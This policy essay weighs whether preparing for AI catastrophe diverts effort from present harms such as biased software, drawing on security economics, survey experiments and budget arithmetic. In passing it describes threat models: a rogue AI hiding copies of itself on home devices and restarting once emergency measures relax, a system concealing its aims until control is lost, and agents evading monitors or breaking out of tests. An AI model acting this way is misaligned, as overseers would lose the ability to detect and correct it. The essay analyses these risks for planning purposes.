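Four cases cannot show how often warnings come true. Suppose experts warned of 200 technological disasters and ten happened. A writer could make the experts look wise by picking four of those ten, or hysterical by picking four of the others. These four cases are also famous, and people tend to forget warnings that led to neither a disaster nor a large bill. A list of warnings would also leave out the disasters that nobody predicted.

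The four cases are too different to average. Engineers could find the date fault by reading a program, but no quantum computer that can break current encryption exists yet for anyone to inspect. None of the four threats has yet caused a catastrophe, so the cases provide little evidence of how well any plan would work in one.

Single cases can still disprove general claims. In July 2026, a threat that had been argued for mainly from reasoning and tests materialised, so it is false that such threats never do. OpenAI had the monitoring software and did not use it, so people don't always take even easy precautions after experts have predicted a danger. The year 2000 computer problem shows that the last moment is not always the most expensive time to prepare.

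To find out how often such warnings are right, researchers would need to record them before anyone knew the outcome, with a date and a definition of what would count as right.

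## Whether catastrophe scenarios draw attention from likelier harms

The main objection to planning for AI catastrophes is that, even if the warnings are right, the same effort could prevent more harm elsewhere. This objection is strongest when critics grant that a catastrophe is possible. Legislators, journalists and engineers have limited time, and nothing sounds more important than the death of everyone, so people can win an argument about priorities by citing extinction, however unlikely it is. Meanwhile, software already wrongly rejects tenants and job applicants, who often cannot find out why. They have little influence, and governments could help them now, without a scientific breakthrough.

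The objection combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Hearing about catastrophes makes the public worry less about present harms. Experiments and surveys can test this.
- Policymakers do less about present harms. To test this, one has to compare the laws they passed with the laws they would otherwise have passed.
- Money and staff move away from work on present harms. The evidence would be in budgets and job records.

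Any of these could be true without the others. A foundation can redirect its grants while the public worries as much as before.

### The same complaint in security

Security experts have long asked people to guard against harms that most of them will never suffer. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) defended computer users who ignore this advice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. The average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that requires more than a second a day from each user therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

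Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He put American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online, which was less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If each of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would be worth $15.9 billion a year, or 265 times the losses.

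Herley thinks experts make this mistake because they describe the worst case, while users respond to the average. If 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year, a victim's loss is 270 times the average user's. He accepts that worst-case analysis is necessary for designing systems and that much security advice does some good, but he objects that experts treat users' time as free.

Herley's argument works well against daily chores for everyone, but less well against contingency plans, which occupy far fewer people. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees makes all of them attend a half-hour briefing on AI disasters every month. At $50 an hour, the briefings cost $300,000 a year. At the same rate, a two-day shutdown exercise for ten engineers costs $8,000. Herley's averages also come from ordinary years, so they leave out any disaster that has not happened yet.

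Employees' patience with security rules is limited too. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort against the benefit to themselves and to the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that managers should treat willingness to comply as a budget that they can use up. *Comply or die is dead*, based on interviews with 126 employees, found that people broke rules mainly when security seemed to conflict with their work. If willingness is a budget, a new rule about an unlikely disaster could make people neglect an older rule about passwords. The interviews make this plausible, but people's explanations of their behavior are weaker evidence than observing what happens when a company adds a rule.

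Fear can also distort the choice between dangers. Florêncio, Herley and Shostack (2014), in *FUD*, criticise uncheckable claims that spread fear, uncertainty or doubt, such as warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" and trillion-dollar estimates of cybercrime. (Saxe's figure of $500 billion to $1 trillion a year is close to the kind they distrust.) Exaggerating one threat forces people to exaggerate the others, because a threat inflated tenfold looks small beside one inflated a thousandfold. Governments and companies then waste money. Bad figures also discourage research, since few people will pay to measure carefully what everyone thinks they already know.

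Florêncio and colleagues argue that inflated numbers spread when somebody gains from a high figure and nobody gains from a low or accurate one. This pattern fits security well but AI less well. An AI company may gain from talk about how powerful its product is, but it also gains from playing down the danger when legislators propose to regulate it. Their essay relies on examples and does not measure how much money exaggeration has wasted. It recommends asking where a number came from and how anyone could have measured it, which would be a useful test for claims about both present and future harms from AI.

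### The objection applied to AI

The worry predates ChatGPT. In interviews from 2022, reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said that superintelligence makes for vivid stories and is easy to talk about, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

The complaint became much more common in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied at once. They argue as follows:

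1. A global priority should be urgent as well as important.
2. If the people who signed the statement thought that current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres. They have not, so most of them presumably think the danger is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict.
3. Existing systems are "already causing much more concentrated harm". They will also increase inequality, and governments and companies will use them to restrict freedom.
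4. People can reduce these harms now, so they should come first. A society that neglects them has little reason to trust itself with larger dangers later.

They add that a person using AI could do whatever people fear from a rogue system, and sooner. They also distrust the company leaders who signed, because those leaders proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position. They compare these leaders to people who hope to make money by handing out fire and still be "trusted as the firefighters".

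Lazar and colleagues argue that extreme risks "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it". They favour taking precautions against harms that have not yet occurred and building institutions that can deal with both present and new risks.

The second step of their argument is the weakest. People may think a danger is ten years away and still want to start preparing now because preparation will take ten years, as in Mosca's rule for replacing encryption. How far off the danger is also matters, and AI has advanced very quickly since 2023. The fourth step is more persuasive, since institutions that have never investigated a biased hiring program will have little practice when something worse happens.

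Other critics said more directly that catastrophe scenarios draw attention from existing harms. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the real problem. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said in October that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also warned against letting speculation crowd out nearer problems. His warning complicates the theory that extinction stories serve technology companies, because he represented one of the largest.

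A UK House of Lords committee took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. But it said nobody could rule out a catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning signs. The article criticizes both sides of this debate for overlooking poorer countries such as Kenya, where people used misinformation as a weapon before modern chatbots existed.

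Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) bases the objection on scarce resources. It recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent problems because the most dangerous systems are far off. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That premise no longer held by late 2026, when AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. Resources are still scarce, but by the essay's own reasoning, more of them should now go to the dangers it set aside.

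A person can agree with both sides in part, as Schneier does. He is a critic of worst-case thinking, but he signed the extinction statement without expecting extinction. In the post explaining his signature, he called it "a really low bar" to put as much effort into AI risk as into future pandemics. He also agreed with Lazar and colleagues that the more urgent harms deserved more weight, and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

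His experience slightly supports the objection. He meant to support a modest request for more effort, but the press reported it as a prediction of doom. His experience also shows that someone can, without contradiction, want more work on catastrophes and still put present harms first.

### Whether the concerns support each other

Some people reply that attention to catastrophes helps with present harms, or at least does not hurt. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025), a security researcher who wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, places both kinds of harm on one spectrum. Carlini argues that the dangers differ mainly in how capable the AI has to be. Criminals could run huge phishing campaigns with models little better than those of early 2025. Mass surveillance would need slightly better models, and mass unemployment much better ones. Extinction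 would need models better than people at almost everything. Carlini attributes all these dangers to AI working cheaply and never refusing an order on moral grounds. A government that wants to watch its citizens, for example, no longer has to pay thousands of people who might object or talk to the press.

Carlini wants people who fear extinction to talk to the public about risks that people are willing to hear about. In turn, he wants those who worry about present harms to accept that fear of extinction is mostly "taking what they're already worried about one step further". The two groups could then make the case together that AI might go badly, and leave their disagreement about how badly until later.

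Carlini's essay also describes how catastrophe scenarios can do damage through lost trust rather than diverted attention. He knows many reasonable researchers who find extinction too much like science fiction, stop believing the people who warn of it, and therefore dismiss nearer risks as well. Carlini was once a sceptic too, and went to a dinner at OpenAI in 2019 to argue that the company's caution about its GPT-2 model was unreasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but he now says this was only because it was so incompetent, and that the people worried about its successors were right.

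The idea of a spectrum is most convincing for computer attacks, because limiting what an AI agent can access helps whatever the cause of the attack. It is less convincing for a program that gives judges unfair advice about parole. Such a program can be very simple. The remedies for it are audits and a right of appeal, which would do little against a system escaping human control. Dangers with a common cause can still need different remedies, and those remedies can compete for money.

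*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) defends attention to catastrophes on other grounds. It responds to a *Nature* editorial that asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. The philosopher Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Wrongly dismissing a real threat to humanity would do far more harm than wrongly investigating an imaginary one, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it. Price gives the example of an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

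In the same example, a false alarm does little harm while the hospital has empty beds, but on a full ward it may deprive another patient of treatment. Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss a possible catastrophe, but it does not determine how much effort to take from other work. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite, and suggests that the same community of experts should deal with both kinds of AI risk, partly because decisions made now may limit what people can do later.

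### Whether the public worries less

Psychologists who study climate change use the term "finite pool of worry" for the hypothesis that people who become more anxious about one danger become less anxious about others. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument that public debate tends to concentrate on a few subjects because attention is limited and people copy one another in deciding what to notice.

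However, people can pay less attention to a danger and still worry about it. Researchers generally found that people paid less attention to climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic but worried about it almost as much as before.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Of the four groups, one read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing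 style the same across groups.

The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Extinction headlines increased concern about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table compares views of present harms between people who saw these headlines and the control group.

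| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of these six numbers are positive, whereas we would expect negative numbers if extinction headlines displaced other worries. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, some of which would seem to succeed by chance, so they also adjusted the results for this. After the adjustment, the only clear effect in the table was the rise of 0.18. The fall of 0.42 had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, narrowly missing the usual threshold of 0.05.

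That fall is the best evidence for the objection in the experiments, but the June study did not reproduce it. Judging from the published figures, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. A simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. People in every group also still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

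"Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because the participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, which is very different from three years of news coverage. The questions also reminded them of present harms, so the experiments measured how much people worry when asked, rather than what they think about unprompted. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper with limited space, an article about extinction may replace one about biased software, and readers then lose whatever concern the missing article would have raised. A survey of readers cannot detect this displacement because it depends on which articles editors publish.

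A test of campaign messages suggests that extinction does not compete very strongly for public attention. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on six themes in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

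The method measures each message's strength only relative to the others, so a message that came last may still persuade many people. It also does not show whether hearing about extinction weakens a message about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy groups that want stronger rules against AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for those rules. If campaigners take this advice, fear of catastrophe will bring present harms more publicity. But campaigners who use job losses mainly to win rules against catastrophe might lose interest in jobs once they have those rules.

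Extinction stories therefore probably don't make the public worry less about present harms, at least after brief exposure to the news. They could still take up space in public debate without changing how much people worry.

### Whether policymakers do less

Policymakers still addressed present harms after the extinction statement. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months later in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In the second half of that year, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

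Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the objection better. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The number of sessions was limited, so one subject did take time from another. The British government replied that other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms and were better placed to do so. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if they do handle those harms.

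Attention to catastrophe then declined, which provides a rough test. If it had been holding back action on present harms, that action should have increased. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments moved their focus away from existential risk, as Brookings notes with approval. But in the United States, President Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, which removed its measures on bias and privacy along with those on dangerous models. The main obstacle to both kinds of measures was opposition to regulating AI at all. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one country and the change of president affected far more than AI policy.

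Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, has since said he was wrong about distraction. He distinguishes the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks the feared harm has occurred in neither case. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind carries some weight because he was one of the distraction argument's best-known supporters and still doubts the forecasts of catastrophe.

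Some people who fear extinction now make the opposite complaint, that campaigns against bias have made the word "safety" so unpopular with some American politicians that it is hard to interest them in catastrophic risks. If each side believes the other is using up its political support, at least one is probably wrong about which side is harming the other.

There is little sign that catastrophe scenarios have reduced action on present harms overall, but nobody knows which laws would have passed without them. A bill on hiring software that a busy committee never discussed would leave almost no trace, so the scenarios could still have reduced action in particular cases.

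### Whether money and staff move

The available figures on funding are old and cover only a few organisations. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year between the same dates. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work but set no timetable.

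These grants show that the extinction statement did not cause funding to collapse immediately, but little more. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the statement. These foundations are also among those most committed to the subject, and would probably be the last to stop funding it.

People can also disagree about what counts as diverting money from present harms. Suppose funders spend $10 million each on present harms and catastrophes one year, and $15 million and $40 million a few years later. Work on present harms has gained $5 million, but its share has fallen from 50% to 27%. A critic would have to show that some of the extra $30 million for catastrophes would otherwise have gone to present harms. If it came from donors who had previously funded asteroid research, work on present harms lost no funding.

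When an organisation moves its own staff, it is easier to see which work loses out. After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI paused some training and transferred people to safety work, which mainly took resources from its development of more capable models. If a company took those people from its fraud team instead, it would be diverting attention from a likelier harm, as critics fear.

Small security teams are the least able to prepare for catastrophes without neglecting likelier harms. Gutmann complained that engineers who replace sound encryption because of quantum computers have less time to repair ordinary flaws, and he is almost certainly right about a hospital group with two people looking after its computers. If both spend a week preparing for an unlikely disaster, nobody installs that week's updates. Of the three claims, this one has the least systematic evidence, but it hardly needs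 any for a team with fixed hours. A manager can find out what an exercise displaced by asking the staff which jobs they put off to attend it.

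## Dividing a limited budget between likely and unlikely harms

A manager can divide a fixed budget by asking where the next dollar would prevent the most damage, without settling whether a rare catastrophe is worse than everyday harm. The answer changes as spending rises, because the first money spent on any danger usually buys the most effective precautions.

Suppose a company has $1 million a year for security, and its staff estimate how much expected loss each block of spending would avert:

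| Spending | Expected loss averted | Averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defences, first $500,000 | $3 million | $6.00 |
| Contingency measures, first $200,000 | $800,000 | $4.00 |
| Ordinary defences, next $500,000 | $600,000 | $1.20 |
| Contingency measures, next $300,000 | $150,000 | $0.50 |

The company should fund the rows in order, starting at the top. The first two rows leave $300,000, which averts another $360,000 if spent on ordinary defences. The best split is therefore $800,000 for ordinary defences and $200,000 for contingency measures, which averts $4.16 million in total. Spending everything on ordinary defences would avert $3.6 million, and an equal split would avert $3.95 million. The last row is not worth funding at any budget, because it averts less than it costs.

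Ordinary defences get four times as much money, but this doesn't imply that the rare event is four times less serious. If the company had only $500,000, it should spend all of it on ordinary defences, even though the rare event would be just as dangerous. A hospital group with two IT staff is in roughly this position.

The split also depends on the estimated probability. If the rare event is ten times less likely than the staff thought, the first $200,000 of contingency measures averts only $80,000 in expected losses, and the company should spend nothing on them. The break-even point is 30% of the estimated probability, where contingency measures avert $1.20 per dollar, the same as the ordinary defences they displace. A company near ruin might reasonably keep the measures even if the probability is lower than that.

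The staff can probably tell from other firms' experience whether they have overestimated the danger of ransomware more than threefold. This is much harder for AI catastrophe, since the yearly estimates discussed earlier differ by a factor of about 200. There is little evidence that catastrophe scenarios have reduced work on present harms overall, but staff with a fixed budget still have to choose how much to spend on each.

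### Measures that help against both

The choice is easier when one measure reduces both kinds of harm. For example, the company might have $100,000 to spend on either ordinary defences, which would avert $120,000 of losses, or extra monitoring, which would avert $115,000 of ordinary losses and $100,000 of losses from the rare event. If the company counted only one kind of harm, it would reject the monitoring. But the monitoring averts $215,000 in total, and it would still be the better purchase if the rare event were ten times less likely, because it would avert $125,000. A company that gives each kind of harm a separate budget could miss this purchase.

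Several measures for AI have this property:

- **Monitoring.** Software that watches what AI agents do can catch a criminal using an agent for fraud, an agent deleting files by mistake, or one breaking out of a test.
- **Incident reporting.** Reports of small failures help companies fix them and may reveal the early signs of larger ones.
- **Tested fallbacks.** A business that has practised working without its AI supplier can cope better with an ordinary outage, a bankruptcy or an emergency shutdown.
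- **Stronger security at AI companies.** The same locks keep criminals from stealing a model and make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

Some of these measures need no new research. Saxe complained to ChinaTalk that AI companies had not applied what researchers already know about monitoring.

Lawfare published a proposal for an AI Security Review Board that would investigate how AI contributed to real incidents. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer attacks until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. That board had part-time members, few resources and no power to compel evidence. An AI board with the same weaknesses might learn only what companies chose to tell it.

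The overlap is greatest for basic versions of these measures. A monitor that recognises known patterns of fraud may miss an AI system that evades detection. A shop's fallback may work for a one-day outage but not for a month without networks. Preparing for the extreme case usually costs extra, and that spending still has to be weighed against other uses of the budget.

Other measures help against only one kind of harm. Audits of hiring software and a right to appeal its decisions do almost nothing about loss of control. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI system that hides copies of itself on home devices. A small program reads the news and restarts the system once people relax their emergency measures. Research on finding such copies would do little to help a tenant rejected by faulty software.

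A few measures reduce one danger but increase another, and no budget can resolve that conflict. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, writes that keeping the best models from the public may prevent misuse but gives more power to the few people who still have them. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Releasing models openly makes them available to defenders and encourages competition, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

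### How far the comparison with a company holds

The argument from security treats society as if it were a careful company, but the two differ in ways that affect the conclusion.

A company bears most of the cost of losing its own systems, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people who had never dealt with the developer. Suppose a system creates $100 million of expected damage a year and 5% of that falls on the developer. A $20 million precaution that halves that damage saves $50 million in total but only $2.5 million for the developer, which therefore has no financial reason to buy it. The harm to outsiders strengthens the case for preparing, but somebody other than the developer must require the precaution or pay for it.

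A company can usually buy insurance as well, but Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers seem to be preparing to exclude AI risks more widely (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a market for AI insurance, which he thinks would speed up AI adoption.

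The lack of insurance strengthens the case for preparing, because nobody else has agreed to pay for the damage. It is only weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, since insurers avoid both the dangers they expect and the dangers they cannot price. It also leaves planners with less information. A premium would reflect an outsider's estimate of the risk, and discounts for good precautions would show which ones the insurer thinks work.

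The third difference is that companies often recover, as Maersk did when it rebuilt its computing in ten days, but an AI catastrophe might allow no second attempt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a series of claims that people can examine separately. One is that the first lethal failure is final. Another is that an AI system would conceal its real aims until people had lost control, so there would be no usable warning.

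If nobody would notice a severe AI harm in time to start a contingency plan, and nothing would be left to restore afterward, the case for prevention is stronger and the case for contingency plans is weaker. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that severe disruption differs from permanent loss. Anyone who claims that a loss would be irreversible must explain why people would have no realistic way to survive or recover.

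The same paper warns against measuring progress only by the share of catastrophes from which people do not recover. Suppose that out of every 1,000 possible futures, ten contain a recoverable catastrophe and one contains a permanent one. A precaution that prevents eight of the recoverable catastrophes cuts the total from 11 to three, but it raises the permanent share from 9% to 33%, which would make the precaution look harmful.

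Some differences between companies and governments weaken the case. A company can learn from attacks on similar companies and rehearse its plan under fairly realistic conditions. It also spends its own money, whereas a government may have to impose burdens on people who reject its reasons. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises this objection. The comparison therefore supports modest public spending on preparation more strongly than it supports restrictions on what people may do.

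### Why cheap preparation does not justify a halt

The argument from security relies on preparation costing little compared with the potential loss. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the company has wasted a small part of one year's budget and can stop paying. People would lose far more if AI development were halted, and they could not get back everything they had lost by waiting.

The contingency plan in an earlier example cost $1 billion a year and would have halved the damage from a $30 trillion catastrophe, so it broke even if the chance of that catastrophe was about one in 15,000 a year. If a worldwide halt cost $1 trillion a year in lost benefits and would certainly prevent the same catastrophe, it would break even at one in 30 a year, a probability 500 times as high. Someone who puts the danger at one in 1,000 a year should support the plan and oppose the halt.

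The result changes if the catastrophe is human extinction. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would cost $80 quadrillion, and the halt would break even if it prevented a one-in-80,000 annual chance of extinction. But a halt could also increase the danger, for example by leaving the work to a less careful country. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely, so this calculation cannot settle whether to halt. Supporters of a halt must also argue that the danger is fairly likely, that cheaper measures would fail and that the halt would hold.

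Supporters of a halt may reply that governments can lift a ban but cannot undo the creation of a hostile superintelligence. Yet even a ban that is later lifted could do permanent harm, because people may die while it delays cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

"Halting AI" can also mean very different things. Barak distinguishes between stopping the training of larger models, improvements to current ones, some or all AI research, wider use, and existing services. Stopping only the first would leave people with the systems they have now, so they would lose much less than if all of these were stopped.

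### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to keep working through an incident and recover from it, whatever caused it. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they describe an intervention as more extraordinary, and in need of a stronger justification, the more it has three features:

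- It restricts people because of harms that officials expect, without evidence that those harms have occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

Their main practical objection to restricting access to AI is that the restrictions would be expensive and fragile. The methods for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Governments would therefore need ever stricter controls, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still make those controls ineffective.

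Narayanan and Kapoor point to how people made the internet safer. After worms caused billions of dollars of damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested programs automatically and distributed repairs more quickly. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Some tools that find flaws far faster than humans have been free to everyone for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

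They also plausibly explain why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and many others to act together, which the US government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies takes only one decision by the executive branch, and it puts the burden on the firms that created the danger.

This argument is strong for dangers that involve misuse, because the attacker still needs materials, access or a weakness in someone's defences. It is less convincing for loss of control. If a company loses control of its own newest model, it hardly matters how soon competitors will have a similar one. Resilience also works only if enough survives an incident for people to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a superintelligent system will escape human control, and they treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, but they advise governments to be ready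 to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

### The case for restricting development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that resilience cannot be enough. They think some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, make attack much easier than defence. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, there may be a period when attackers can use AI to break into critical systems that nobody has yet secured. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. Scher and colleagues think at least one of these dangers is overwhelmingly likely to appear.

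They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. The agreement would measure a training run by the number of calculations it uses:

1. Countries would ban runs above 10^24 calculations, slightly less than some models near the leading edge had used by 2025.
2. Inspectors would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24.
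3. Smaller runs would need no approval.
4. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but consider it necessary, because better methods have been reducing the number of calculations needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 calculations today would need about 4 × 10^21 in five years, too few for inspectors to monitor.

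Their reasoning differs from the argument for preparing for unlikely events. They cite estimates of around 10% for human extinction and say that no government would accept such a risk elsewhere. Spread over 50 years, a 10% risk is about one in 475 a year. That is far above the break-even probability for the halt in the extinction example and well below the break-even probability for the $30 trillion catastrophe. Their case therefore depends on extinction in particular being a serious possibility, and on the halt working.

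They acknowledge that a halt would have major drawbacks. People would lose useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. If the United States halted alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement.

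Barak thinks the best reason for a pause is to let safety research catch up, but warns that a pause would be hard to verify and could protect the leading companies from competition. Saxe would welcome a pause if every American and Chinese developer joined, but he does not expect them to. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks competing incentives could make even a slowdown unlikely.

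Amodei favours slowing improvements so that safety work can keep up, but he still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the danger very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal.

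A two-week wait is a small enough burden to be justified by the argument from security, if it gives staff time to find serious faults. It is unclear whether two weeks is long enough, because some tests take months.

### Tracking the signals first

Saxe would begin by finding out which risks are appearing. He told ChinaTalk that this is probably more important than preparing for any one future, because nobody can predict exactly how AI will change computer attacks. He proposes an observatory to track how attackers and defenders use AI and to advise policymakers. He says donors would provide at least $10 million, but he still needs someone who understands AI and security and can estimate things that nobody observes directly, such as how ransomware gangs use AI.

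The company in the budget example can calculate what such information is worth. If its staff think their estimate for the rare event is equally likely to be right or ten times too high, they should still choose the $800,000 to $200,000 split, which averts $3.8 million on average. If they could learn the truth before deciding, they would avert $4.16 million or $3.6 million, an average of $3.88 million. They should therefore pay up to $80,000 to find out, but only if they would get the answer before spending the budget.

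Saxe's example is the US government's decision to delay Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because they were good at finding software flaws. He argues that an observatory would have shown defenders using AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers mostly tricked people or used known flaws. This, he says, would have shown the government that releasing the models sooner was safer on balance. He may be right, but attackers did not have the new models during the period observed, and they might have changed their methods after a release.

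In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council to interpret the warning signs. Its members would start by looking for the most alarming explanation that is still believable, then decide how to respond in case it is correct. This could encourage the worst-case thinking that Schneier criticises, but the council would also have to record the evidence against each explanation. Easterly thinks the government could create the council without a new agency or law.

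Measurement works well for dangers that grow gradually and leave traces, such as cybercrime. It is less reliable for an AI system that hides its intentions, so a year without recorded incidents would be weak evidence of safety. The cheap measures that help against both kinds of harm should therefore begin before the observatory has results.

### Commitments that wait for a warning sign

A government or company can also agree now to take a costly step later if a stated warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the usual form, in which a developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying its work if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that users cannot get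 such help from the model and that terrorists cannot steal it.

This promise is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can all accept it. Suppose the tests cost $2 million a year and the safeguards would cost another $50 million if the tests found the ability. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance that the ability will appear next year expects to pay $3 million. A worried colleague who sees a 60% chance expects to pay $32 million, but thinks the safeguards will probably be needed. The sceptic would probably reject a rule that required the full $52 million whatever the tests found.

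The warning sign is hard to recognise. The ideal experiment would test whether novices with an AI model are better able to build the weapon than novices with only ordinary resources, but this would be too dangerous. Researchers can use a harmless substitute for the weapon, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers rely on simpler tests, such as biology questions, which can show that a model is probably far from the dangerous ability but can't confirm that it has it.

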